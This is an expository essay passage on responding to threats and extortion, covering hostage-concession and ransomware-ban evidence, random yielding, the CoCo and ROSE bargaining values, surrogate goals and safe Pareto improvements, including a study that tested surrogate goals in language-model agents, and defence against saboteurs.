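After 2001, the share of American cases with concessions fell to 10.7%, about the same as Britain's, even though refusing had become very dangerous for the hostages. A democracy can apparently keep refusing concessions for years, but the United States does so while letting families pay. President Obama confirmed in 2015 that the government would not prosecute them.

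### Italy's frozen assets

Italy tried to close off private payments as well. A 1991 law provided for freezing the property of a kidnap victim and close relatives, so that they would have nothing to pay with. A freeze is stricter than a pledge or a fine because it doesn't depend on a frightened family's resolve. Bob wanted this sort of commitment when Alice threatened him with her button, but here the state imposes it.

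Kidnapping for ransom in Italy peaked in the late 1970s and had already fallen a long way by 1991, when the country outlawed ransom payments. It became much rarer during the 1990s, and supporters of bans sometimes credit the law, but the police were also getting better at finding gangs and their hiding places. Jenkins thinks that outlawing ransoms had little apparent effect in either Italy or Colombia.

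The law could also have lowered the recorded number of kidnappings by discouraging families from reporting them. A family that expects its bank account to be frozen has a good reason not to call the police. If it pays with money borrowed from friends or held abroad and tells nobody, the kidnapping never enters the records. Some of the fall must be real, since a wealthy person's disappearance is hard to hide for long. It is impossible to tell how much of the fall the law caused without a similar country that had the same gangs and policing but no freeze.

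### Ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand money for it. Ransomware attacks should be better for studying refusal, because they are numerous, the criminals mostly want money, and they often take payment in cryptocurrency, which leaves a public trail.

North Carolina was the first American state to ban ransom payments by public bodies, in a budget law of November 2021. The statute, North Carolina General Assembly's *State entities and ransomware payments*, bars state agencies and local governments from paying or communicating with an attacker who has encrypted their data and demanded a ransom. Florida followed in 2022, after several of its cities had paid six-figure sums, according to StateScoop's *Time will tell if states’ ransomware payment bans curb threat*. Under Florida's one-sentence rule, Florida Senate's *Ransomware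 incident compliance* (2023), state agencies, counties and municipalities may not "pay or otherwise comply with a ransom demand". The rule doesn't mention communication or set a penalty.

North Carolina reasoned that intruders would lose interest in public bodies that couldn't even negotiate, according to Mondaq's *To pay the ransom or not to pay the ransom*. Route Fifty's *North Carolina First State to Prohibit Agencies From Paying Ransoms* (2022) reports that lawmakers there and in Pennsylvania also suggested that the hackers would look for victims in other states. That would help North Carolina but not the country as a whole, much as the council's refusals might send its letter-writers to the next town.

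Nobody seems to have published a careful before-and-after study of either ban. Such a study would be hard to do because North Carolina's law also requires public bodies to report attacks, so recorded attacks could rise after the ban even if actual attacks fell. It would need figures from before the law that didn't depend on victims coming forward, and a comparison with similar states.

The United Kingdom has been moving towards a larger ban. The government opened a consultation in January 2025 and confirmed that July that it would go ahead. Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that 72% of respondents supported a ban for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and 60% thought it would deter attacks on them, though these are opinions rather than evidence of deterrence. The proposal then seemed to stall. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience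 might* noted that it was missing from the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans.

The UK's proposed ban on ransomware payments returned on 3 December 2026, in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). It would bar hospitals, schools, councils, power stations and transport hubs from paying, and medium and large businesses would have to report attacks. The government said it would put the measures into its National Security Bill. The ban was not yet law at the time of the announcement, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* noted that the government had given no timetable and hadn't said how it would enforce the ban.

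The UK's planned ban on ransomware payments may not prevent many attacks. In early 2025 the think tank RUSI held a workshop with 38 participants, including security chiefs, insurers, lawyers and officials. According to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026), some of them expected little change, because most attackers are opportunists who don't single out Britain, and British victims are probably only a single-digit percentage of the world's total. Suppose the share is 5% and British victims pay as often as everyone else. If they all stopped paying, an indiscriminate gang would lose 5% of its income. If its attacks fell in proportion, British organisations would still face 95 attacks for every 100 they face now, and they would have given up the option of paying. The planned ban covers only some of these organisations, so it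 would reduce attacks by even less in this way.

A ban could do more if gangs avoided the organisations it covers. They can presumably tell a hospital from a car dealer, but often only after breaking in, when they have done much of the work. Respondents to the British consultation were also divided about exemptions. Exempting hospitals with patients in danger would be humane, but gangs would then know which organisations can still pay.

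The share of victims who pay is uncertain. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares some industry estimates, and *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) cites an older survey.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Older survey of business representatives | Executives at firms that had been hit who reported a payment | 70% |
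| Sophos, a security company | Victims who paid and got their data back | 56% |
| Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency | Negotiations that ended in payment | About 30% |
| Chainalysis, for 2025 | Victims who paid | Fewer than 30% |

The figures in the table, read from top to bottom, don't establish a steady decline. Sophos may have asked companies about their worst incidents, which they are most likely to pay for, and not every victim negotiates. None of the figures comes from a government. The British government thinks that significant cases go unreported, and mandatory reporting would at least give it a better count.

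Total ransom payments are a little more informative. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) cites industry estimates of $220 million in 2019, $983 million in 2021 and over $1 billion in 2023, all probably too low because victims keep quiet. Chainalysis puts 2025 at around $820 million, the second annual fall in a row, according to Help Net Security. Payments can fall because victims are more determined not to pay, or because they have better backups and don't need to. Lower payments also don't imply fewer attacks, since a gang that earns less from each victim might give up or might attack more victims to make up the difference.

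There is less evidence on how refusing to pay affects ransomware victims than on how it affects hostages. Sophos reports that more than half of the victims it surveyed paid and recovered their data, which suggests that paying often works. A Computer Weekly article raises the concern that hospitals could be unable to read their patients' records, and a security company executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine expects long disruptions for organisations that obey the ban. The American bans could test these predictions, but only if someone compares how long public bodies there took to recover.

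### Threats too rare to count

The estimates most favourable to refusing are that concessions bring 64% to 87% more kidnappings, which would mean a refuser gets 53 to 61 for every 100 that a conceder gets. That reduction is slightly less than the halving that would make refusing the better policy for a council that uses expected value, and far less than the 95% cut needed by one that weights floods at ten times their probability. The real gap between always and never paying may be wider than the one the economists measured, and people who send threatening letters may respond differently from kidnappers. Still, the assumption that refusing cuts threats to a fortieth looks very optimistic.

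Threats to destroy a whole town are much rarer than kidnappings, and there may be no earlier cases to learn from. Suppose such threats arrive at random, and a council that has announced it will never pay receives none for 30 years. If the true rate were one every ten years, a quiet period that long would still have a 5% chance of occurring. The record is therefore decent evidence against a rate of one per decade, but it barely helps distinguish one every 50 years from one every 5,000. It also doesn't show how many threats the town would have received if it had been known to pay.

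People who threaten to cause a disaster also have less evidence about whether their target will give in. Guerrillas in Brazil could see what the last kidnapping had gained, and a ransomware gang finds out every week who pays. Someone who plans to threaten a town once in his life can look only at how the council handled smaller demands, and he may reasonably think that a council which refused to pay for its stolen files will behave differently when 10,000 people could drown.

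Governments' behaviour with hostages suggests he might be right. They have broken promises not to concede, or let others concede for them, when only a few lives were at stake. The pressure would be far greater with a town at risk, so a long record of refusing small demands is weak evidence that a government would refuse a large one.

Hijackings are an exception. For decades, governments put the passengers' safety first and let hijackers change course. After September 2001, a hijacked plane might be heading for a skyscraper, and the American government considered shooting such a plane down with everyone on board. The much larger danger made the government less willing to comply, because complying no longer kept anyone safe. The council's problem is different, since it thinks the letter-writer would leave the town alone if paid.

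## What can an agent do besides always yielding or always refusing?

Past hostage-takings suggest that refusing demands seriously harms current victims and protects future ones by an uncertain amount. An agent that finds both always yielding and always refusing too harmful could choose between them at random, bargain under rules that don't reward threats, or redirect the threats towards something harmless.

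### Yielding at random

Alice gains from wiring her button only if Bob yields more than a third of the time, so he can sometimes yield without giving her a reason to wire it.

Suppose a threatener gains *G* when the target yields and loses *k* by carrying out the threat after a refusal. If the target yields with probability *y*, making the threat is worth, on average,

*y* × *G* − (1 − *y*) × *k*.

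This is negative whenever *y* is below *k*/(*G* + *k*). For Alice, who stands to gain $1,000 or lose $500, the threshold is 500/1,500, or one third.

If Bob yields 30% of the time, Alice loses an average of $50 by threatening him, so she is better off leaving him alone. If she threatens him anyway, he loses an average of $7,300, compared with $10,000 if he always refuses.

The same method works in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, the one who swerves loses 1, and each loses 100 in a crash. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 2. Let's call that the fair result. Now one driver commits himself to going straight. If the other always swerves, the commitment earns 5 and everyone will want to make it. If the other never swerves, they crash. But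 if she swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver gets

0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85,

which is slightly less than the fair 2. He would have done better to toss the coin. She loses an average of 3.97, which is far better than losing 100.

Whether the other driver swerves depends only on what he stands to gain, so he can't improve his position by committing early. This doesn't fully answer the symmetry objection, because he might still commit, hoping she will give up on the dice and swerve.

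Yudkowsky has suggested a similar rule for dividing money when people honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose one person proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or refuses, which leaves them both with nothing. If the second person thinks an equal split is fair and is offered $4, she accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then gets just under $5 on average, so he gains nothing by offering less than half, but they still usually make a deal. The rule works less well if he can try again. He could offer $1, which she accepts just under 5/9 of the time, and offer $5 if she refuses. That would earn him about $7.20 on average.

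### When the remaining risk is a flood

Random yielding works poorly against threateners who back down after a refusal, because they lose nothing by trying. In the formula, *k* is the threateners' average loss after a refusal, with bluffers included. Suppose the council's letter-writer would suffer the equivalent of a $5 million loss if he flooded the town, mostly through prison, but only 1 in 10,000 such writers would do it. The average loss is then $500, ignoring postage and the risk of arrest for sending the letter. If each letter demands $50,000, the council can pay in response to just under 1% of them without making the threats profitable, which removes only about 1% of the danger.

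If the writer is certain to carry out the threat, *k* is the full $5 million and the council can pay much more often:

| Demand | Highest chance of paying that doesn't reward the threat | Remaining chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 99% | 1% |
| $1 million | 83% | 17% |
| $5 million | 50% | 50% |
| $20 million | 20% | 80% |

The writer can't profit by asking for more, because the chance of payment falls as the demand rises. But even the top row leaves the town with a 1% chance of a $1 billion flood, 100 times the yearly risk that justified the barrier. The expected loss is about $10 million, which a council that weights floods at ten times their probability would count as $100 million. Under maximin, a 1% chance is as bad as a certainty, so paying at random is no better than refusing.

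The council also has to abide by the result. If the dice come up "refuse", it will still want to pay the $50,000, and a writer who expects it to roll again has no reason to be deterred. The council would have to give the decision to someone it can't overrule, which is as hard as committing to a flat refusal.

When the threatener would lose nothing by carrying out a threat, *k* is zero and, under the formula, the agent should never yield. An agent that doesn't know what the threatener gains or loses can't work out a safe probability, so it should usually refuse. Random yielding is therefore most useful when carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener a lot and the target only moderately, which is rarely true of a threatened disaster.

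### Bargains that don't pay for the power to destroy

The Chicken example compared the threatener's gains with a fair result, which is easy to choose when the two drivers are in identical positions. In less symmetrical cases, some mathematically attractive definitions of fairness reward threats.

One option is the CoCo ("cooperative-competitive") value, which applies when two parties can pay each other. Each party chooses a fallback, which is what it will do if talks fail. They take the actions that produce the largest total and split the gain over the fallback equally. Alice's best fallback is to press the button, which leaves her $500 poorer and Bob $10,000 poorer. Leaving the button alone saves them $10,500 in total, and half of that is $5,250. Alice's share minus the $500 she would have lost is $4,750, so Bob should pay her that amount, which is more than the $1,000 demand he had been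 worrying about.

Diffractor discusses this problem in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. If someone acquires a way to hurt you without gaining or losing anything themselves, and you would pay $1,000 to avoid it, the CoCo value entitles them to $500. This gives everyone a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting people, even if nobody ever uses them.

Diffractor objects that Alice wouldn't want to press the button if the talks failed, and that she names it as her fallback only because she knows Bob will pay to avoid it. Diffractor suggests allowing only fallbacks in which each side does what is best for itself given what the other does. Alice's fallback would then be to leave the button alone, and Bob would owe her nothing. But many games have several such fallbacks. In Chicken, either driver could go straight while the other swerves, and the rule doesn't determine which.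 A reader also pointed out that people could gain by changing their preferences before the bargaining starts, much as a blackmailer might turn himself into a sadist.

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value, avoids the need to choose a fallback. The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction". For two parties, it works as follows:

1. One party moves first. It chooses an action and assumes that the other will respond in its own interest.
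2. The first party pays the other just enough to choose the response with the largest total instead, and keeps what is left.
3. The second party gets the rest of the largest total that the two could have achieved together.
4. The parties repeat the calculation with the order reversed, and each one's ROSE value is the average of its two results.

The example of the upstream town with the reservoir shows the difference, both with and without a power station to buy its water. Releasing the water does $200,000 of damage to the council's town.

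| Upstream town's position | Payment under the CoCo value | Payment under the ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Earns $30,000 by releasing the water | $115,000 | $30,000 |
| Loses $5,000 by releasing the water | $97,500 | Nothing |

The ROSE value compensates the upstream town for what it gives up by holding the water, but not for its ability to cause a flood. This result agrees with Elhauge's distinction between a warning and a contrived threat, although it comes from a calculation about bargaining.

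Diffractor proved more generally that players' ROSE values stay the same if everyone gets buttons that destroy other players' payoffs, however powerful the buttons are. Players can press these buttons alongside any other action, without reducing their own payoffs. To see why the values stay the same, suppose the first mover's action leaves the second mover with a best response worth $100, while the largest total available is $160. The first mover keeps the $60 difference. If he also destroys $50 of the second mover's money, both figures fall by $50, so he still keeps $60.

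There is a stronger argument for the ROSE value when one party can act and the other can only pay. Diffractor showed that it is then the only rule that satisfies five conditions:

- Each party gets at least what it could guarantee alone.
- Duplicate options make no difference.
- The parties don't leave any joint gains unclaimed.
- Extra options never hurt the party that acts.
- Free buttons for destroying the other's payoff earn nothing.

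Diffractor didn't have an equally satisfying proof for games in which both parties can act.

A more serious limit, which Diffractor acknowledges, is that the result covers buttons that do the same damage whatever the other player does, while most threats depend on what the other player does. Suppose the council is planning a canal. A northern route would be worth $100,000 to the town and nothing to its neighbour, and a southern route would be worth $40,000 to the town and $50,000 to the neighbour. The neighbour's ROSE value is zero. Then the neighbour finds a free way to flood the northern route and nothing else. If the neighbour moves first, the town's best response is worth $40,000 and the largest total is $90,000, so the neighbour takes $50,000. If the town moves first, the neighbour gets nothing. The ability to flood the northern route has raised the neighbour's ROSE value to $25,000.

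This still improves on the CoCo value, because what the neighbour earns depends on how much it wants the southern route, not on how bad the flood would be. But if both sides develop enough threats like this, the result is roughly a coin toss over who gets their way. A button that goes off unless Bob pays also seems to be a conditional threat, if paying counts as one of his actions. A commenter on Diffractor's proposal claimed to have found a rule that resists conditional threats, but said it still needed a lot of work.

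The ROSE value can also give very little to people who aren't threatening anyone. Another reader imagined a baker who has already baked a loaf and gets only one cent for it, because his only alternative is to throw it away. The reader suggested agreeing on a price before baking, when the baker can still save the cost of the ingredients. A contractor who builds a flood barrier before signing a contract would be in the same position.

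### Redirecting threats with a surrogate goal

Random yielding and bargaining rules can make threats less profitable, but the target still suffers the full harm if someone carries out a threat. In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed giving an agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal meant to direct threats at something whose loss hurts nobody.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, illustrate surrogate goals with a business owner who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. A rival might threaten to spend $100 on negative advertising unless he leaves the local market. Before any such threat arrives, the owner can make his agent care as much about the rival burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent yields, the owner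 leaves the market, as he would have if it had yielded to the advertising threat. If the agent refuses and she carries out her threat, she loses $100 and he is unharmed.

The rival loses nothing by switching, because burning $100 costs her the same as buying $100 of advertising and the agent is just as likely to yield. A policy of refusal, by contrast, works by making her worse off, which gives her a reason to resist it or commit first. The owner also doesn't need to estimate how likely she is to threaten him, which he would have to do before paying her a fixed sum to leave him alone.

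The threatener will switch to threats to burn money only if she believes that the agent really cares about burnt money. Suppose driving the owner out is worth $1,000 to her and the agent yields to 70% of advertising threats, so she expects to gain $670 from making one. If she suspects that the agent would yield to only 60% of threats to burn money, she expects $560 from those and will go back to advertising threats. Her suspicion would be reasonable, because the owner has an obvious incentive to tell his agent to ignore threats that can't hurt him.

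Even a rival who trusts the agent completely has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent a little less likely to yield to ordinary threats, but a rival who has never heard of surrogate goals will then meet more refusals and may do more harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, describes making the harmless threat slightly cheaper instead. If the agent treated $90 of burnt money like $100 of advertising, the rival's expected gain would rise from $670 to $673, which might compensate her for the risk that the surrogate doesn't work.

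### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, an idea Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that has this effect however they would otherwise have bargained. They don't have to agree on what is fair or know how the talks would have gone.

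The owner's case shows what "safe" adds. Suppose leaving the market costs him $1,000 and the advertisements would do $5,000 of damage.

| Chance that the agent yields | Rival's expected gain from either threat | Owner's expected loss, advertising | Owner's expected loss, burnt money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $120 | $4,200 | $200 |
| 70% | $670 | $2,200 | $700 |
| 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

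The surrogate helps the owner in the first two rows and makes no difference in the last. The rival gains the same amount as before in every row.

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement changes what happens when talks fail. Two parties could bargain as they otherwise would, but agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent. In one of its examples, two AIs negotiate over their successor's values. One demands half the influence whatever happens, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Each could keep its demand but promise to struggle for control without the device if the other has made a matching promise.

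These arrangements only work if they don't change what the parties demand. An owner who knows that nobody can hurt him may tell his agent to refuse everything, which would leave the rival worse off than before, so she wouldn't cooperate. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that would rule this out. Under *participation independence*, an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had declined to take part. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would decline. An agent that demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known the other side would decline. The Center is unsure whether the second condition is necessary.

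An owner who gives his agent a surrogate goal, such as preventing money from being burnt, should do so first and then let the agent set its own demands. If the owner sets the demands himself, he can be stubborn at no risk, because he knows the surrogate will absorb the consequences. An agent that already cares about burnt money has a reason to be less stubborn.

The parties might also prefer different safe Pareto improvements and bargain over which to use. Anthony DiGiovanni and others showed in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, each party would choose to take part and none would do worse than if it had conceded everything. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, these assumptions include that the parties commit at the same time and can verify how the others would have responded to different commitments. People can rarely verify this about each other, but computer programs that can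 inspect each other's code might be able to.

### Would a surrogate help the town?

A surrogate goal would remove one of the worst consequences of refusing threats. If the council refuses a man who threatens to flood the village outside its boundary, the villagers suffer for a policy they never chose. If he had threatened to burn his own money instead, the council could refuse without endangering anyone.

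But the letter-writer would have trouble finding a suitable surrogate, because it would have to cost him as much as the flood, and he probably doesn't have $5 million to burn. If the council accepted something cheaper, threats would become easier to make, since far more people can burn a $100 bill than can open a guarded sluice gate. Cranks whose letters carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flood could then make threats they could certainly carry out. This is why the Center on Long-Term Risk compares surrogate threats only with ordinary threats that are equally credible.

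The surrogate also doesn't reduce how much a threatener can extract. A council that weights floods at ten times their probability has to weight the burnt money just as heavily, or the threatener will prefer to threaten a flood. The council will therefore pay as much as before. Someone who wants revenge on the town won't accept a harmless substitute. Surrogate goals better suit threateners who want something specific, can carry out their threats, and can examine the agent they are dealing with.

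### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could give surrogate goals to agents based on language models, the programs behind chatbots. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. Each scenario has three versions: one with an ordinary threat, one with a threat to burn money that would cost the threatener the same amount, and one with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its online directory, and threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn its own money.

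The researchers wanted a model to yield to threats to burn money exactly as often as it had originally yielded to ordinary threats. In early tests, some models seemed inclined never to yield, which would have made the task trivial. Even strong models often yielded to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote longer instructions that told the models to yield to serious threats and ignore silly ones. They ran each scenario 20 times to measure how often a model yielded.

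They compared four methods:

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- *Fine-tuning*, which means further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to respond to threats to burn money as it would to the matching ordinary threats. It trained on 69 scenarios, and the researchers tested it on the other 32.
- A three-step procedure split the task into separate prompts. The first asked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, the second translated any such threat into an ordinary one, and the third asked for a decision on the translated version.
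- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation.

The three-step procedure hides the surrogate from the model when the model makes its decision, because a model that knows the threat can't really hurt anyone might be less willing to yield. The rival has the same worry about the owner's agent.

Fine-tuning gave the closest match between the two kinds of threat, followed closely by the three-step procedure, while the single prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same across the models, although GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that it had three-step results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios. The two better methods left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, unlike the single prompt.

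A surrogate goal could also have side effects. An agent that cares about burnt money might waste its owner's time campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers tested for this with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. They compared how often the models tried to prevent it before and after the change:

| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
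|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, answer only | Poor | More than 10% |
| Single prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | Slightly over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1% to 5%, depending on the model |

The researchers thought a change of more than 10% would be unacceptable in most circumstances. The single prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores didn't fall. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure overall, because it matched responses almost as well as fine-tuning and had fewer side effects.

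These results show that the technique is feasible, but the models are old. The researchers did their fine-tuning in April 2024, when GPT-3.5 was already weak. They also instructed the models to yield to serious threats, which newer models may be less inclined to do. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), models that rejected another agent's request despite its threats dismissed the coercion as irrelevant in 77% of cases.

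The experiments also had no threateners, so they provide evidence only about the agent's half of the arrangement, not about whether a rival would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to burning money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. They also point out that their models could only yield or refuse. A real business owner might answer negative advertisements with a campaign of his own, but he has no obvious equivalent response to someone burning money. A real threat might also harm a third party, whom the surrogate would leave out.

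The three-step procedure depends on the model recognising a threat in the first step. The researchers told it in the prompt to ignore natural hazards such as earthquakes, and some of the 1,216 scenarios used the word "threat" for a natural hazard, as when a bush fire threatens a house full of cash. This was a fairly easy test, because in the scenarios with deliberate threats the threatener stated what he wanted and what he would do if he didn't get it.

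## How should an agent treat attackers who make no demand and threats made to look like accidents?

The letter-writer states a demand, but some saboteurs make none because they only want to cause damage, so the council has nothing to pay or refuse. Others want something but make the harm look like an accident, and the council can't refuse an extortionist if it thinks rust caused the harm.

### Saboteurs who look for the weak spot

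Suppose the council has ten units of money to protect two districts. A flood would do 100 units of damage in the harbour and 80 in the old town. The yearly chance of a flood is 0.1 in the harbour and 0.3 in the old town. Each unit of money cuts the damage by 4 in the harbour or by 5 in the old town.

Against the river, each unit spent on the harbour reduces the expected loss by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and each unit spent on the old town reduces it by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The council should therefore spend everything on the old town, which cuts the damage there to 30 and leaves an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 + 0.3 × 30 = 19.

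A saboteur who can flood either district and sees these defences will attack the harbour, where he does 100 units of damage. To limit the damage, the council should spend about 7.8 units on the harbour and 2.2 on the old town, so that he would do about 69 units in either place. But the expected loss from flooding by the river then rises to about 28.

| Units spent on harbour / old town | Expected loss from the river | Damage from a saboteur who picks the worse site |
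|---|---|---|
| 0 / 10 | 19 | 100 |
| 2.9 / 7.1, in proportion to expected losses | 22 | 88 |
| 7.8 / 2.2 | 28 | 69 |

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues derive this difference in *Nature plays with dice* (2009) for any number of sites where damage falls steadily with spending. The best policy against chance concentrates money where it has the most impact, while the best policy against an adversary spreads it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither matches the common practice of dividing a budget proportionally, one version of which is in the middle row.

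A council that faces both dangers has to choose between the rows. Moving a unit from the old town to the harbour adds 1.1 to the expected loss from the river and reduces the damage a saboteur can do by 4. The move is worthwhile if the chance of an attack this year is above 1.1/4, or 27.5%. Below that, the council should plan for the river and accept that the harbour is exposed. A council that followed maximin would choose the bottom row even if there were no saboteurs, so it would spend money as if someone were choosing where the river floods.

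The example treats the saboteur's effort as fixed. In *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, Zhuang and Bier (2007) let the attacker choose his effort after seeing the defences. In one of their examples, the chance that an attack does damage is *a*/(10 × (*a* + *d* + 1)), where *a* is the attacker's effort and *d* is what the defender spends. If the damage is worth 500 units of effort to him, his best levels of effort are as follows.

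| Spending on defence | Attacker's best effort | Chance of damage | Chance if his effort had stayed at 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 11.5 | 12.5 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 30 | 8.4 | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| 49 | 0 | 0% | 1.1% |

Moderate defences make this attacker try harder, to make up for the lower chance of success. They still help, but less than the council would expect if it assumed his effort was fixed. Strong defences make the attack not worthwhile, and at 49 he gives up. An attacker who values the damage at 10 or less never attacks, so the council needn't spend anything to defend against him. Zhuang and Bier offer the model for its qualitative lessons, since a real defender could seldom estimate the numbers.

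They also show that a defender generally does at least as well by letting the attacker see her defences as by keeping them secret. Secrecy makes no difference to how well a flood barrier works.

### Can a saboteur have a probability?

The council might try to handle saboteurs the way it handles rivers, by asking experts how likely each attack is. The US Department of Homeland Security has used this approach, calculating risk as the probability of an attack times the probability that it succeeds times the consequences.

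Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that estimating how likely an attack is can change how likely it is. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and an attacker sees the list. He may avoid the top two, because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. He then carries out the middle one, so the ranking turns out to be wrong. Another attacker might have no idea what will work and copy whatever the experts rate as most likely to succeed. Their ranking would then prove correct even if they had made it at random.

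Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can learn things the defender doesn't know. In Brown and Cox's main example, everyone agrees that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000. If the attacker picks the plan more likely to succeed, the defender should concentrate on defending against B.

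But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. If it will, which has a 60% chance, he uses it. If not, he tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Concentrating the defences on B saves 0.6 × 900,000, or 540,000 lives on average. Splitting them saves 0.6 × 800,000 plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000, or 576,000. If he could research both plans, he would find 28% of the time that neither would work, and he would not attack. A defender with strong defences may therefore gain by letting saboteurs find out how strong they are.

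Records of past attacks can similarly mislead defenders about which type of attack is more dangerous. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, which seems to favor hardening the town against A. But the attackers know that they have elite and ordinary teams. Elite teams succeeded in 50% of their A attacks and 10 of their 11 B attacks, while ordinary teams succeeded in 5% of their A attacks and 10% of their B attacks. Both kinds of team were more successful with B, and its overall success rate was low only because elite teams seldom tried it. Hardening the town against A could lead them to use B more often.

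Brown and Cox were criticising an article by Ezell and four colleagues (2010), which, as Rios and Rios Insua note, defends traditional methods such as event trees. These diagrams trace the possible consequences of an initial failure and attach a probability to each branch. Ezell and colleagues argued that every probability depends on what the person estimating it knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from earthquakes in this respect. In a later letter, Ezell and a co-author replied that intelligence analysts already take account of what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternative methods would work on real problems.

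Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't use facts they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They also cited an evaluation of an American crisis-forecasting system with a target of 80% accuracy. Very simple models that relied largely on past conflict came close to that target but missed every new outbreak.

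Brown and Cox are right about fixed probabilities, but they haven't shown that a defender can do without probabilities. Their better answer of 576,000 lives depends on the chance that the attacker will discover that B works. If the defender can't estimate that chance, Brown and Cox recommend listing the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the defence whose highest expected loss across the list is smallest. This is a limited form of maximin, and the council could use it for saboteurs while using expected value for the river.

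The council may also not know whether its saboteur adapts. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, compare the two possible mistakes using estimated terrorism losses for 47 American urban areas and a budget of $675 million. In one version, a non-adaptive attacker strikes New York or Chicago with equal probability, whatever the defences. An adaptive attacker strikes wherever the expected damage is greatest. These are the expected losses from one attack:

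| The government plans for | Non-adaptive attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A non-adaptive attacker | $7.5 million | $57 million, in San Francisco |
| An adaptive attacker | $20.9 million | $20.9 million |

Planning for a non-adaptive attacker when the attacker is adaptive costs an extra $36 million, and the opposite mistake costs an extra $13 million. Planning for an adaptive attacker is therefore better unless the chance of a non-adaptive one is above 73%. Shan and Zhuang found thresholds at least that high in their main cases and above 58% when they varied the budget, though they say the threshold can fall below half in extreme cases.

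### Punishment without a demand

Some people want the council to change its behaviour but never say so. Suppose a firm loses the contract to maintain the sluice gates, and its owner jams a gate now and then while a competitor has the work. The council notices that the gates fail less often when his firm looks after them, so it gives him the contract back without suspecting sabotage.

*Implicit extortion*, the LessWrong post about attackers of this sort, calculates when the method is profitable. A manipulator wants $100 from a target, and whenever the target doesn't pay, he spends $500 to do $150 of damage. The target soon learns by trial and error that paying costs less than not paying. From then on, it pays nine times in ten and experiments with not paying once. In ten rounds, the manipulator collects $900 and spends $500 punishing the one refusal, so he keeps $400. With these figures, he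 profits as long as the target refuses less than one time in six.

Training the target could be expensive for an attacker, who would have to punish its frequent refusals at first. He can avoid this by starting with rewards. He might pay the target $20 whenever it sends him $10, shrink the reward once the habit has formed, and then begin punishing the target when it doesn't send the money. A program that learns only from results will make the same choice whether it is earning a reward or avoiding a punishment.

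A target that suspects nobody, like the company facing a rival's smear campaigns, has no threat to refuse, so even Fiona, who refused the perfect predictor, would keep paying. Trial and error won't correct this mistake, because a simple learning program adjusts its behaviour faster than the harm from being known to pay builds up.

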